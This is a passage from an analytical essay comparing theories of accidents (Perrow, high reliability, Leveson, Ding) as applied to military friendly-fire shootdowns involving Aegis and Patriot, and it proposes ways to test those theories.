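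The model also works where no weapon fires automatically. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey applied it to the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters by US fighter pilots. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Commanders had accepted this as a safety measure because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots had orders to turn anti-jamming off when they talked to aircraft on a certain list, but Black Hawks weren't on it. The helicopters also had permission to enter the area before the fighters had swept it, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

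These rules interacted much as Perrow describes, but the coupling was loose. The targets were slow helicopters, and the lead pilot had time to fly past and look at them. He then fired without waiting for the approval his rules required. This kind of accident evidently does not require tight coupling, which is a point in favor of Leveson's model over Perrow's.

The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) says that Leveson deals with the same features of systems as Perrow but is more confident that engineers and managers can make such systems safe.

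### Decisions made years earlier

The highest of McCarthy's seven levels is the joint headquarters in Qatar, and none of the levels includes Raytheon, which built Patriot, or the Army office that bought it. Ding argues that the decisive errors often happen in the organizations that buy and build a system. US military software usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing it is expensive.

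He expects this process to cause accidents by producing confusing controls and displays, leaving designers ignorant of how people will use the system, and making known problems too costly to fix.

His best evidence on Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the main contractor. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA left the feature out, and the crew of USS Vincennes did not have it in 1988. Jaffe also says that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

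Congressional auditors criticized the tests of Aegis because crews could often deduce when and from which direction a test attack would come. The auditors published this criticism three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews in March 1988, so hindsight can hardly explain it. In contrast, Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the report by Fogarty's investigators and none to RCA.

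Ding's account of Patriot relies largely on Hawley, who told him that one early control panel was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley writes of an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation comes just before the Army's formal deadlines, when little of the design can still change.

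This explains why known faults in Patriot stayed unfixed, which Perrow's theory does not. But Jaffe's story is one man's memory of an argument that became important only after the airliner was shot down, and engineers must have made many other suggestions that nobody remembers. The story also shows that consulting an experienced user is not enough if his boss can overrule him. Better software might not have saved the airliner, since the ship's crew correctly stated its rising altitude in their own radio warnings.

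A bigger problem is that the waterfall process was so common. If nearly all US weapons of the period were developed this way, the fact that it preceded three accidents is weak evidence that it caused them. Perrow's complaint about investigators who ignore the plants that ran safely applies here.

Ding offers one contrasting case, the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software that its own programmers had developed in close contact with users. When the surge in flights overloaded the software, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours. The quick fix is impressive, but this is a single success over 17 days, with software that schedules aircraft and does not have to tell friend from enemy.

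### Whether Perrow's theory can be refuted

Critics of Perrow also question whether any evidence could prove him wrong. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system could still have a normal accident tomorrow, however long its clean record. Accidents do not seem able to count against the theory either, because almost any accident looks complex once investigators have listed its causes.

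In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If he did, it would be circular to explain those accidents by complexity and coupling.

The best reply is that Perrow's strict definition excludes some events, such as Chernobyl and the attack on USS Stark. This makes a fair test possible. Engineers could rate each weapon and mode for complexity and coupling from its design documents, without knowing its accident record. Other people, who had not seen the ratings, could sort the accidents into system accidents and component failures. If Perrow is right, system accidents should make up a larger share of the accidents in modes that the engineers rated complex and tightly coupled. In the same footnote, he wrote that his scheme needed testing on systems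 he had not used to build it.

"Sooner or later" can also be tested if someone supplies a rate. Suppose a defender of the theory predicted one system accident per 900 battery-days on average. There would then be only a 5 percent chance of going 2,700 battery-days without one, which is 45 days for 60 batteries. But Perrow gives no rate, so a clean record would count only against the defender's number.

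The strict definition also leaves the theory with few accidents to explain. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. None of the shootdowns described here clearly meets the strict definition, though the F/A-18 shootdown comes close. Scharre's looser version, which allows for failures that people knew about and could have prevented, covers both Patriot cases, but it would also cover almost any accident with several causes.

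Leveson and colleagues try to refute Perrow's theory with accident rates. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, although Perrow put both in his most dangerous quadrant. Mining ranks low on his chart but has historically been very dangerous. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's claim concerns the kind of accident more than the number. They themselves say that comparing systems with different hazards makes little sense. They are more convincing when they criticize Perrow for rating whole industries, since two designs in the same industry can differ greatly, as can two modes of one weapon.

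### Evidence that would favor each theory

The rival theories are not much easier to refute after an accident. Researchers can decide that the organization was not highly reliable after all, and they can always find a missing constraint or a point at which someone could have consulted users earlier. All four theories can account for the Gettysburg shootdown, since a helicopter landing and a faulty IFF combined unexpectedly, the strike group had grown used to broken equipment, news of the faults did not reach the people who needed it, and the fleet's software had a shared defect. To tell the theories apart, researchers need observations that only some of them predict.

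| Theory | Would favor it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Unforeseen interactions cause a larger share of accidents in modes rated complex and tightly coupled beforehand | The share is the same in simple or loosely coupled modes |
| High reliability | With the same equipment and air traffic, wary crews make far fewer mistaken shots | Wary crews make as many |
| Leveson's control model | Gaps that analysts find in advance predict where shootdowns happen, and closing them helps | Units without accidents have just as many gaps |
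| Ding's software theory | Weapons developed with early help from users have fewer accidents in similar conditions | The way a weapon was developed makes no difference |

High-reliability theory is probably the easiest to test, because the Army could put many Patriot crews through the same simulated air battle and compare their mistakes. Ding's theory may also become testable, because the Navy is moving Aegis toward more continuous software development, and analysts could eventually compare ships running older and newer versions of the software.
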